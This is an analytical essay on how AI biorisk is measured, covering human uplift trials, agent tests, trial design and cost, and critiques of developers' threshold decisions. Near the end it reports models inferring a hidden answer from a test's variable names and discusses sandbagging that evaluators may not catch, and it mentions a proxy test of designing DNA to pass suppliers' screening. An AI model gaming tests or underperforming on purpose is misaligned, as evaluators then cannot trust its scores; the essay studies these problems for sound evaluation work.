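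Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached the CB-2 threshold.

With only six pairs, the ranking could easily be due to luck. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The exercise also had no pairs working without the model. World-leading experts would probably have beaten general microbiologists if neither had used AI, but nobody measured by how much, so it is unknown how large an advantage the model removed.

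Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialists and three generalists. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which group, and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. A reversal like this would be expected if the groups were close, given how few people took part. Together, the exercises are reasonable evidence that a generalist with this much help can compete with a specialist on this task. They don't show that the two are equal, or that the same would hold on a task with less published research.

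The specialists kept one visible advantage, which was that they noticed problems the model had not pointed out. For example, they saw that some of the crop's resistance genes would work against each other. These contributions may matter more than an average score suggests, because a plan that is excellent in most respects can still fail over one unnoticed interaction.

Graders in the Mythos 5 exercise estimated that the pairs' plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic compares this with the 16 hours the pairs took. If the estimates refer to a team's working days, the average implies that the work went 36 times faster. If they refer to one person's, it went 18 times faster, because two people worked for two days each. Across both interpretations and the full range of estimates, the speedup could be anywhere from 10 to 48 times.

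No team did the work without AI, so the figure is based only on the graders' judgement. Even experienced researchers are often wrong about how long a project will take, and these graders were estimating work they had not done. They may also have estimated how long it would take to write the document they were grading, rather than to reach an equally useful answer. A model can produce a long plan almost as easily as a short one, but a team working without AI might have needed only ten pages. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but they had not tried it without the model.

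Testers could easily check such estimates by giving the graders several plans that people wrote without AI, hiding the real working times, and asking for the same kind of estimate. If the graders guessed 60 days for a plan that took 20, readers would know to divide the graders' other estimates by about three. A control arm would be better, but one that needs 70 days per team is rarely practical. Researchers could instead give control teams the same 16 hours and compare the quality of the plans, which would measure a gain in quality rather than time saved.

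### What a person adds or takes away

A person can improve on an agent's work by supplying knowledge the agent lacks, noticing an error or choosing the best of several attempts. The specialists in the crop exercise supplied knowledge. In expert testing, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 presented overly optimistic plans but readily revised them when someone objected. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into later steps.

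People can also make the result worse. They can overrule a correct answer, leave out part of a good plan, or ask for the wrong thing. Outside experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic planted scientific flaws in their requests and found that the model often detected a flaw but carried out the request anyway. An agent that chose its own approach might have avoided the flaw. Anthropic also observed that the model's performance dropped rapidly when the user steered it poorly, and that chemists with more expertise got more out of it.

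The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues probably lost some of the models' good work in these ways. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, they scored about half as high as a model alone. If they never turned a wrong answer into a right one, they must have lost about half of the model's right answers, either by rejecting them or by never obtaining them, perhaps because they asked a weaker model or asked badly. More than 80% of the participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, but people without much biology may not be able to tell when a check has succeeded. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

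Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This doesn't prove that deference caused the better scores, because people may defer more readily on questions that are easy for the models.

Whether a person helps also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a person spoils 10% of an agent's good plans and rescues 20% of its bad ones. By the delegation formula given earlier, the person raises the success rate of an agent that scores 30% alone to 41%, but lowers that of an agent that scores 90% to 83%, because the better agent produces more good plans to spoil and fewer bad ones to rescue. At these rates, the person lowers the success rate of any agent that succeeds more than two-thirds of the time alone.

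Real people would adapt to some extent. They might learn to leave a reliable agent alone, which would reduce the damage. But a better agent's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. A tester therefore can't measure the human contribution with one model and assume it will be the same with the next.

### A trial with four arms

Separating these effects requires a trial in which people and agents attempt the same task under conditions that differ only in who does what. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three arms: the internet alone, a chat assistant, or an agent that can also take on whole tasks. In a fourth arm, the agent would work without a person. All three AI arms would use the same model version.

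The following success rates are invented, but they show why all four arms are needed.

| What people do with the agent's work | Internet | Assistant | Agent-assisted | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve it | 20% | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Leave it as it is | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Damage it | 20% | 40% | 45% | 60% |

In every row, an ordinary uplift trial would find a gain of 20 percentage points, and an ordinary autonomous evaluation would report 60%. With the agent's help, people's gain over the internet arm could be anywhere from 25 to 55 points, which only the agent-assisted arm measures. Comparing that arm with the assistant arm shows what people gain from being able to delegate, and comparing it with the agent alone shows what the person adds or takes away.

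The last comparison mixes the effect of people's instructions with the effect of their edits. Researchers can separate these by saving the agent's first complete version in the agent-assisted arm and grading it along with the final one. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time with the testers' instructions, its first versions for participants succeed 50% of the time, and the participants' final versions succeed 55% of the time. The participants' instructions lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points, and their edits raised it by 5. A developer could address the drop with better instructions and the incomplete recovery with better ways of checking the work. This method only works if the agent finishes a full version before the person intervenes, so it suits a written plan better than a task the person and agent work on together for weeks.

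The agent needs the same goal, reference material and tools whether it works alone or assists people. Giving it specialist software only when it works alone would repeat the problem in the Mythos Preview trial. It should also have the same computing budget, unless the researchers want to study what people gain from running it repeatedly. Everyone's work should have a common format and a length limit to keep the graders blind to who produced it.

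Specialists in using AI should not accompany every participant in one arm and none in the others, because researchers would be unable to separate the specialists' skill from the agent's. To measure what these specialists contribute, researchers can randomly assign them to half of the agent-assisted participants. They can also recruit both generalists and subject specialists and divide each group evenly among the three human arms. This would show how far apart the two groups are without AI, a comparison missing from the crop exercises.

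A trial like this needs many more people than the studies above. With a standard deviation of 1.5 critical failures, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about 35 people per arm to detect a difference of one failure. Detecting a difference of 0.3, the gap between the agent and the assisted biologists in April, would take about 390 per arm.

The agent arm makes some of this easier, because researchers can add runs without recruiting anyone. Suppose they measure success or failure and want to detect a 10-percentage-point difference between people assisted by the agent and the agent alone, with success rates near 50%. With equal numbers in both arms, they need about 390 people and 390 runs. If they run the agent enough times to know its success rate almost exactly, they need only about 195 people.

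Adding participants won't correct for errors they share. People in the control arm mostly make their own mistakes, but one flaw in a model can affect everyone who uses it. In a scenario trial with Mythos 5, for instance, Anthropic found that all five teams settled on the same general class of biological agent. If the model happens to be unusually good or bad at the chosen task, a trial with a hundred participants will give a precise but unrepresentative result. Researchers should therefore divide participants and agent runs among several versions of the task and check whether the arms rank in the same order on each.

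They should also name their main comparison in advance. Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, and if none of the differences were real, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. For a threshold about helping novices, the natural choice is the agent-assisted arm against the internet alone. Comparing the agent-assisted arm with the agent alone can then help explain the result, even if the trial is too small to measure the person's contribution precisely.

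## Checking whether a result would hold outside the test

Even a trial with all four arms measures only the people, models and tasks in it, while a safety decision concerns people outside the trial. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of an AI safety evaluation what biologists ask of any experiment, which is what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. When a claim goes beyond what was measured, there are often signs of this in the data. A tester who finds them can sometimes tell whether a result is too high or too low, even without knowing by how much.

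### Trial participants and real users

Human uplift trials differ from real misuse in at least six ways.

| Difference from real use | How it shows in the data | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Participants use AI badly | Vague questions, features nobody tries | Too low for practised users |
| Participants care less than an attacker would | Absences, giving up after one failure | Uncertain, since determination helps both arms |
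| Participants work alone | Long delays over problems a colleague could solve | Often too high for teams, whose members already help each other |
| The trial ends too soon | Many people still making progress on the last day | Too low if hardly anyone finishes, too high if AI mainly saves time |
| Newer models have come out | Current models answer the same questions better | Usually too low |
| Participants have the wrong background | Results vary with training inside the trial | Either direction |

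METR considers it unknown whether trials like Active Site's overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the trial. It thinks they may underestimate it, mainly because people take time to learn to use a model well and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running.

If a capability threshold concerns beginners, their poor use of a chatbot is part of what the trial should measure. It biases the result only if beginners outside the trial would get more practice than the participants did. Researchers could estimate the effect of practice by giving a random half of the AI arm several weeks of practice on unrelated problems before the trial starts.

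The effect of motivation is harder to predict because persistence might add to the AI's help or replace it. Suppose 10% of participants succeed with the internet and 20% with AI. If greater determination doubled both rates, uplift would rise from 10 points to 20. But determined people without AI might eventually find the same answers online. The rates might then be 30% and 40%, which would leave uplift at 10 points and cut the ratio between the rates from 2 to 1.3. Randomly offering some people in each arm a much larger bonus for finishing would show which case is closer, at least for the levels of motivation that a bonus can produce.

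If a trial includes people with each relevant background, testers can reweight its results to match the people of concern. Suppose uplift is 4 points for people with no laboratory experience and 14 points for those with a little. A trial in which one participant in ten has experience would show an average of 5 points. If half of the people of concern have experience, a better estimate for them is 9 points. Testers can't adjust Active Site's result this way to estimate uplift for professional scientists, because all its participants were novices.

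### The scientists in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes five cases in which working scientists used AI for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic disrupted this activity between December 2025 and August 2026. It does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their institutions and countries.

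One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous influenza virus. The researcher worked at a credible institution and probably had access to physical samples. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. In a third, a platform that served dozens of life scientists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

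These people had training, colleagues and laboratories, which Active Site's novices lacked, but the novices had models without safety classifiers. The influenza researcher could get help with the most sensitive work only from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on the others blocked it. Anthropic judged the resulting uplift to be limited and mostly clerical.

One of those models was Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's 2025 plan-writing trial, people using Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the internet-only group. The two findings are compatible if the model can fill gaps in a trial participant's plan but adds little to what a specialist already knows. The finding about the researcher is weaker evidence, because Anthropic estimated the uplift by reading the conversations, without a control group.

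Much of AI's benefit to scientists like these may be saved time. In the cybersecurity part of the same report, Anthropic assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The grant application completed in an hour is an example of speed, but nobody measured how long the applicant would have needed without Claude, and much work remains between an application and a finished experiment.

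The platform that redirected refused requests raises a different problem. A trial usually compares one model with the internet, but if the best model is withheld, someone who can switch to the next best loses only the difference between the two. Suppose people succeed 20% of the time with the internet, 40% with a competitor's model and 45% with the new one. A trial would correctly measure an uplift of 25 points for the new model, but withholding it would lower these users' success rate by only 5 points.

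The five cases cannot show what share of dangerous users are scientists. In one search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search that starts from institutions will mainly find people who work in them, and would miss a beginner working alone or anyone using a model downloaded to their own computer. The cases are therefore a good reason to add trials with trained people, but not to drop those with novices.

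### Where the novices with AI went wrong

Trial data can also mislead researchers about why people failed. In Active Site's trial, where AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, only 12 of the 77 people with AI completed the cloning task. The original analysis by Hong and colleagues made poor manual skill look like the cause. Sixty people had requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. If 56 people had the right materials and only 12 succeeded, the other 44 must have failed at the laboratory work.

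Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, rechecked the records and found a problem with the 56. Participants had to choose from a bank of 17 items, and many had requested several items, only some of which were right. The researchers therefore used each participant's laboratory notebook to record what they had used in their last attempt.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
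|---|---|---|
| Received access to AI | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 of the 56 people could have succeeded in their last attempt, however skilful they were. Of the 44 failures, 27 came from decisions that people could have made correctly at a computer, which leaves 17 people who failed at the bench with a workable plan. The apparent success rate at the bench therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

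The participants' conversations indicate why so many chose wrongly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice and handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. The researchers had expected the models to be particularly useful here, since the choice was purely computational and a model with enough context should have been able to get it right. The models may not have caused every wrong choice, though, and the notebook entries don't show whether a participant followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

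The 41% is a rough estimate of how well novices do at the bench once they have a correct plan. With 29 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 60%. The 29 may also have been more careful or more able than the others, which would have helped them at the bench too. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say the rate "could be as high as" 41%.

Judging people by their last attempt adds errors in both directions. Someone might have chosen correctly at first, failed at the bench, blamed the choice and switched to a wrong one. Under the new count, that failure becomes a planning mistake, so bench success looks too high. Someone else might have found the right combination in the final week and run out of time, which makes bench success look too low.

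If the 31 people who requested materials but used the wrong ones or the wrong method had instead received and followed correct advice, the total number of successes would be 12 plus 31 times their success rate at the bench. Depending on that rate, the total could be anywhere from 12 to 43.

| Bench success of the 31 | Total successes | Share of the AI arm | Difference from the internet-only arm (18%) |
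|---|---|---|---|
| 41%, like the other 29 | 25 | 32% | +14 points |
| 20% | 18 | 24% | +5 points |
| 0% | 12 | 16% | −3 points |

Better advice on this one decision could have changed nothing, or it could have turned a small deficit into a gain of 14 points without any improvement in participants' hands-on skill. The calculation holds the internet-only arm's results fixed. It also covers only one of the three tasks, so the effect on completing all three would have been smaller.

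### Rerunning the digital step

Researchers can test whether newer models give better advice on a decision like this without repeating an eight-week trial. They can take the novices' messages, with any attached files, and send them to a new model many times. The choice has few correct answers, so a program can mark most of the replies. Rodriguez and colleagues think that trials with 2026 models could find greater uplift, because these models no longer make several of the mistakes.

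Using the novices' real messages is important because an expert would ask a better question. But a conversation is hard to replay with a new model, because a participant's second message responds to what the old model said and may make no sense after a different reply. Researchers can send only the opening message, but that probably makes the new model look too weak, since people often supply the crucial details later. They can also have another AI system play the novice, but it is likely to write more clearly than a real novice, which would make the new model look too strong. Recruiting new novices to do this step alone would avoid both problems and should take hours instead of weeks.

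A model's correct advice helps only if novices act on it. If a new model were right in 95% of reruns and novices acted on correct advice 80% of the time, 76% of them would make the right choice, compared with 48% (29 of 60) in the original trial. Researchers can estimate how often people follow correct advice by comparing the original conversations with the notebooks. Multiplying the new share of right choices by 41% would then give a first estimate of success at the whole task among people who request materials, though this estimate would include the uncertainty in the 41%.

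### How much protection tacit knowledge gives

The reanalysis is relevant to a longer argument about whether laboratory inexperience protects the public. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a written procedure in the right order or recognise common problems takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

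They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the easier skills. They cite several examples as evidence that many people can acquire these skills, including the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering living systems each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that laboratory skills are not rare, but they are weaker evidence about someone working in secret, because most of those students had teachers to correct them and growing bacteria is one of the easier laboratory tasks.

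For the opposing view, Jia and colleagues cite the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which stresses the "tricks of the trade" that a difficult procedure requires. OpenAI similarly hypothesises in its risk assessments that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It says that further laboratory trials may change its conclusions about what its models enable.

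Active Site's trial offers some support to both sides. Most participants learned to measure liquids and keep cells alive, as Jia and colleagues would predict, but few completed all three core tasks. Active Site attributes the low completion rate to the tasks' difficulty, the compressed timeframe and the participants' inexperience, and only inexperience is a lack of tacit knowledge. The reanalysis is also inconclusive. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed, which is a substantial barrier, but the 12 who succeeded had been beginners less than eight weeks earlier.

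Part of the disagreement is about what kind of know-how AI can supply. Jia and colleagues distinguish know-how that experts could write down but usually don't from muscle memory, which nobody can convey in words. A chatbot can provide the first kind if it has learned from enough expert writing, and GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's quiz about that kind when refusals counted as successes. The quiz cannot measure whether a model can help someone who lacks the manual skill.

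A trial could test the disputed point more directly by giving every novice the same expert-checked plan, so that the result would not depend on who could choose a correct one. Half of the novices, chosen at random, would also have an AI to consult at the bench. The success rate without AI would show how much protection inexperience provides once the plan is right, and the difference between the groups would show how much of that protection AI removes. The trial would have to run long enough for beginners to practise, or failures caused by a short deadline would again be mistaken for a lack of skill.

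### What an agent does not meet in a test

A test done entirely on a computer can score an agent too high or too low because it leaves out the physical steps. The score can be too high because a grader may accept a plausible figure that would ruin the work in the lab. Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and predicted yields that turned out to be guesses. Testers can look for this problem by checking whether the agent derived its figures or made them up. The score can be too low because, in a real attempt, a person could report what went wrong and the agent might correct the plan. Testers can check for this by giving the agent a realistic report of a failure and grading its revision.

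Simulated suppliers can also make an agent's score too high or too low. A mock shop in the brewing test accepts any order it has in stock, while a real one might ask questions, deliver late or refuse to sell, so the agent's score would be too high. The score would be too low if a real shop assistant would have pointed out that the customer had forgotten the yeast and the mock shop did not. Evaluators can detect either error by varying the simulation. If the agent's success rate falls sharply when the shop sends one unexpected question, the original score depended on an unusually easy supplier.

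Some evidence about acquisition comes from real-world use. Anthropic describes a procurement manager who used Claude to find suppliers and draft correspondence for goods with both civilian and military uses, and combined it with browser agents that collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender. The case did not involve biology, but it suggests that test results on the clerical part of acquisition would hold with real sellers. It is much weaker evidence that an agent could complete a purchase by itself, because an experienced professional directed the work.

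In cybersecurity, the test environment and the real one are much more alike. In most of the operations in its threat report, Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group stole login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. These operations are evidence that autonomous hacking scores reflect real ability, at least against ordinary targets. They are weaker evidence of ability against the well-defended systems in OpenAI's Critical threshold. The public record has no comparable cases of agents completing biological work, so biological scores still depend on arguments that the tests resemble real work.

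The prompts in an agent test are often better than a real user's. A well-written prompt specifies the goal, the relevant files and what a finished answer looks like, which solves part of the problem for the agent. The STEM fellows who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. A score obtained with an expert's prompt therefore overstates what a novice could achieve with the agent, though it may be accurate for an expert.

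This may help explain why digital and laboratory trials gave such different impressions of the same generation of models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks, but each task began with a written question. Active Site's novices had to realise that they had a question, then work out what to tell the model. Running an agent on both the testers' prompt and a sample of novices' prompts would show how much of a score depends on the wording. The difference between the two scores should be smaller for agents that can search the files themselves than for a chat assistant that receives only what the user provides.

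### Proxies and leaked answers

A proxy task is useful only if success at it predicts success at the real task. Suppose an agent passes 80% of a set of design tasks, but only half of the designs that pass would work in a laboratory, along with a tenth of those that fail. Its real success rate is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

Another agent might pass only 60% of the tasks, but nine in ten of its passing designs would work outside the test. If a tenth of its failed designs would work too, its real success rate is 58%, and the test scores would rank the two agents in the wrong order.

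Anthropic is increasingly concerned that one of its own proxy tests is weak evidence of whether a model's designs would work. In the test, models try to design DNA that would pass suppliers' screening and still function, and a program marks each design against five criteria. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one of ten targets. The program may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not function. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future system cards.

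A score may also not reflect how practical an answer is. On a similar test, SecureBio gave the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol the highest score it had recorded, but judged that the model's approach would be inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out. GPT-6 Astra later produced the first answer to get full credit on both of that test's criteria. According to OpenAI, SecureBio's experts still had concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability, which left its practical feasibility uncertain. Experts raised these concerns after reading the answers, and testers could make such review routine by having experts read a random sample of passes and failures without seeing the marks.

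Two proxy tests for the same skill can also lead to opposite conclusions. OpenAI measures laboratory troubleshooting with two sets of questions. One uses glaring errors planted in published procedures, and the other uses subtler errors planted in experts' unpublished procedures. The threshold for each set is roughly the score that the top fifth of PhD experts reached. With refusals counted as successes, Astra scored 45% on the published procedures, below the threshold of 54%, and 63% on the unpublished ones, far above the threshold of 36%. Batalis cautions that finding planted errors is not direct evidence that a model can help with a failed experiment. Astra's results suggest that a model's score on one set of planted errors also doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

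OpenAI has retired two tests of biological design. One compared DNA designs by using other models to predict how well they would work. OpenAI was concerned that an AI system could improve its score by copying those models' mistakes, without gaining real biological ability. Its newer tests score predictions against unpublished laboratory measurements, which removes that problem and makes it unlikely that a model has seen the answers.

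The other retired test leaked part of its answer. The model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which ones would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but that number was meant to be hidden from the model. When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from the name of a variable in the test software.

If a task counts as solved only when the model picks exactly the right candidates, a random guess among the 32 possible answers succeeds about 3% of the time. If the model can tell that exactly one candidate is right, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of OpenAI's 30% threshold and requires no understanding of proteins. The leak evidently did not raise Astra's published score, which was 0%. But that score is hard to interpret, because a model that cautiously answered "none of them" every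 time would also score 0%, however well it understood proteins.

Leaks make scores too high, and testers can look for them by renaming files and variables and running the test again. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform, which makes its score too low. OpenAI concluded from experiments with Astra that it would probably be unable to reliably catch covert attempts to do this.

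A model's memory of its training data can inflate its scores, as a leak can. In one of OpenAI's hacking exercises, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw in the task, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI suspects that exposure to past flaws inflated Astra's scores on the whole set of exercises, so it built another set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On the new set, Astra still took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, so memory alone cannot explain the improvement.

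## Cost, time and how soon a result expires

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. METR compares this with the cost of two sets of biology questions, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), and concludes that cost is less of a barrier to trials than people assume. But SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes a "cost cliff", with benchmarks at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and adequately sized trials in the millions. The virology test fits SecureBio's range for benchmarks but LAB-Bench cost far more, so the disagreement is partly about which benchmark is typical. Neither of METR's examples is an agent test, and a test's cost doesn't show how many models it can be used on or how long its results stay useful.

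### What the next model adds to the bill

| Cost | Human uplift trial | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Task design and pilots | Once | Once, until the test saturates |
| Ethics approval | Once, plus amendments | Only for the human baseline |
| Laboratory | For as long as people work in it | None if the task is digital |
| Comparison group | Once, if the models run side by side | Once |
| Participants' time | Again for each model measured separately | None |
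| Grading | Again for each participant | Mostly done by a program |
| Computing | Again for each model | Again for each model |

It is easy to underestimate how much piloting a trial needs. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a laboratory procedure that is both realistic and hard enough would take an immense investment in volunteers. They suggest choosing a procedure that fits the threat and making it harder with a short deadline, missing materials or mislabelled samples. That would save some searching, but the team would still have to pilot the obstacles, since Active Site's tasks turned out to be too hard even without added obstacles.

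An agent test also needs people, but for far fewer hours. The human baseline for ABC-Bench cost roughly $7,000, at $200 for each of the 34 submissions that Liu and colleagues scored, or about $39 an hour. Active Site's participants attended 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions on average, which comes to about 22,600 hours, 130 times as many as the ABC-Bench experts spent. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have improved their experts' later work, so a team that economises on its baseline may end up with one that a model beats too easily.

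Once the baseline and the marking program exist, testing another model mostly means paying for its runs and reading some transcripts. Maintaining the test adds to the cost. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, but anyone comparing a new model with an old one has to rerun the old one after an update like this.

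METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there. Adding two new models partway through Active Site's trial cost almost nothing, but it did not show the effect of either one separately. To measure a model separately, the organisers would need another group of about 77 people. This extra arm would cost about $300,000 if they paid participants $20 an hour and spent $70,000 on materials, though these figures and the rest of the estimate are assumptions. That is less than a sixth of what the original trial cost, because every AI arm can share one control arm.

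Making a trial more precise costs more than adding variety. Detecting a 5-point rise would take 406 people per arm, according to the earlier sample-size table. A trial of that size would cost about $4.5 million at the same assumed cost per person.

A trial done entirely at a computer needs no laboratory and can take much less of participants' time. The 47 people who did the longer tasks for Zhang and colleagues spent at most 13 hours each, or 611 hours in total, which is under 3% of the participant hours in Active Site's trial.

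### Trials and release dates

METR regards a lack of talent, especially of people who can run the operation, as a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. Its laboratory sessions began on 26 June 2025, and four frontier models came out while they were running. The paper by Hong and colleagues is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the sessions began.

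METR puts the usual gap between the end of training and the planned release at days or a few weeks, which is too short for an eight-week trial. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days to test the model's ability to do AI research. Testers can start sooner if they accept an unfinished model. METR (2026) published observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 that are dated 23 September, 47 days before the release, which is still less than eight weeks.

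If a team had started a trial of Mythos 5.1 on its release date, 1 September 2026, and worked at Active Site's pace, its results would appear in late April 2027. Anthropic published the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks after releasing Mythos 5.1, and released Mythos 5.2 after ten weeks.

Developers therefore run shorter exercises with people, or none. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. The contents page of the Claude Opus 5 system card lists only automated evaluations under biological results. For Mythos 5.2, 32 people worked on two scenarios for 16 hours, according to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the work on one scenario without the model would take 15 working days. In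 the crop exercise with Mythos 5, the equivalent average was 72.5 days. Because the tasks were different, these figures do not show that the newer model saves less time. Changing the task also makes it harder to follow progress from one model to the next.

### Which results go out of date

A finding of no uplift can stop being reassuring as soon as a better model appears, but a finding of large uplift stays relevant for longer, because the next model will probably help at least as much unless its safeguards block the help. The control arm's result may last longest, since it depends on what people can do without AI. A later team could compare a new AI group with Active Site's old control group and save the cost of recruiting another. However, participants would not be randomly assigned to the two groups, so any difference in recruitment or laboratory staff would look like an effect of the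 model.

SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", which are cheap digital tests whose scores rise and fall with how much models help people in a trial. Researchers would then run these tests on each new model, so that the trial's results stay useful for longer. The idea is promising, but a trial that pools all its models in one arm provides only one data point for comparing test scores with uplift. Separate arms for weak and strong models would provide more.

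An agent test can no longer rule out danger once models pass it, and its human baseline can also become outdated. One of Anthropic's tests, a design task using RNA sequences, compares models with 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has assessed since 2018. Specialists today have better software than they did in 2018.

Testers can sometimes postpone replacing a test by scoring the same work differently. On the RNA task, Anthropic found that two new measures, accuracy on the top 5% of sequences and the median quality of a model's designs, separated recent models better than the original measures did. Rescoring costs very little, although a new measure may lack human results to compare with.

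### Cost per model per month

A simple formula combines these differences:

cost per model-month = (B + n × m) ÷ (n × u)

B is the fixed cost of each test or trial, m is the cost of measuring each model, n is the number of models tested before the team needs a new test or trial, and u is the number of months each result informs decisions. Saturation lowers n, so the team must pay B again sooner.

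The example below takes its totals for the trial and the question sets from METR. Everything else is an assumption:

- A result is useful until 12 months after testing begins. The trial reports after eight months, which leaves four, and the agent test reports after one, which leaves 11.
- The trial has one-off costs of $1.6 million, including the control arm, and each AI arm costs $300,000.
- The agent test costs $400,000 to build, the same as the Virology Capabilities Test. Each model costs $25,000, made up of 300 attempts at $50 and $10,000 of staff time.

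| Case | Calculation | Cost per model-month |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of one model | $1.9m ÷ (1 × 4) | $475,000 |
| Trial of one model, reporting after four months | $1.9m ÷ (1 × 8) | $238,000 |
| Trial of four models in separate arms | $2.8m ÷ (4 × 4) | $175,000 |
| Agent test that lasts for eight models | $0.6m ÷ (8 × 11) | $6,800 |
| Agent test that lasts for two models | $0.45m ÷ (2 × 11) | $20,500 |
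| The same, at LAB-Bench's price | $2.95m ÷ (2 × 11) | $134,000 |

Reporting the trial's results four months sooner halves the cost of its evidence, and testing four models at once cuts it by almost two-thirds. The cost of the agent test's evidence depends most on how many models each version can test before it becomes outdated. If each version lasts for only two models, testing eight requires four versions, at a total cost of $1.8 million, nearly as much as Active Site's trial.

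METR makes a similar point about benchmarks. If their main value was to show that models could not beat experts, and models now beat most benchmarks within months, the annual costs of benchmarks and trials differ less than their purchase prices do. SecureBio replies that a benchmark typically lasts a few model generations and can be informative even after it saturates. That helps a developer that only wants to rank models, but a developer that needs to rule out an ability still has to pay for a replacement.

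The agent test is cheaper in every row, but a month of evidence from it isn't equivalent to a month of evidence from a human trial. Agent runs can't show whether novices can keep cells alive, however many are done, so the formula is most useful for comparing ways to answer the same question.

### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for replacing scarce specialists. They agreed with the decision but objected that it relied too heavily on slow, subjective work by a few people. The expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also worried that such work would become impractical as models improve faster, and noted that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test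 for CB-2 since May.

The reviewers recommended more experts as well as new automated tests. They estimate that scientists who combine machine learning and biology earn $150 to $250 an hour. At $200, twenty experts working 16 hours each would cost $64,000, so money should not prevent the use of more experts. Finding twenty suitable people who are free during the right fortnight is harder than paying them.

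The reviewers were also concerned that no outside organisation had assessed the chemical and biological risks before release. The short release window only partly excuses this, because METR completed a preliminary assessment of AI research ability in the same period. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests itself.

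The reviewers' other objection, noted earlier, was that people received 2 to 10 times the model's resources on the RNA design task. The model had a million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers don't show how they calculated the ratio, and their own wage and token figures give 6 to 15, but people had more resources on either estimate.

Anthropic ran the task with a larger budget (24 hours of tool use and two million tokens), and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But in that version the model also received eight reports from earlier attempts, with their scores, so the improvement can't be attributed to the budget alone.

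The smaller budget probably didn't change the decision. Even with it, Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th percentile of human participants at prediction, and one run beat the best participant. Anthropic decided against CB-2 because experts found weak ideas and poor judgement elsewhere, so the small number of experts is a more serious objection than the smaller budget.

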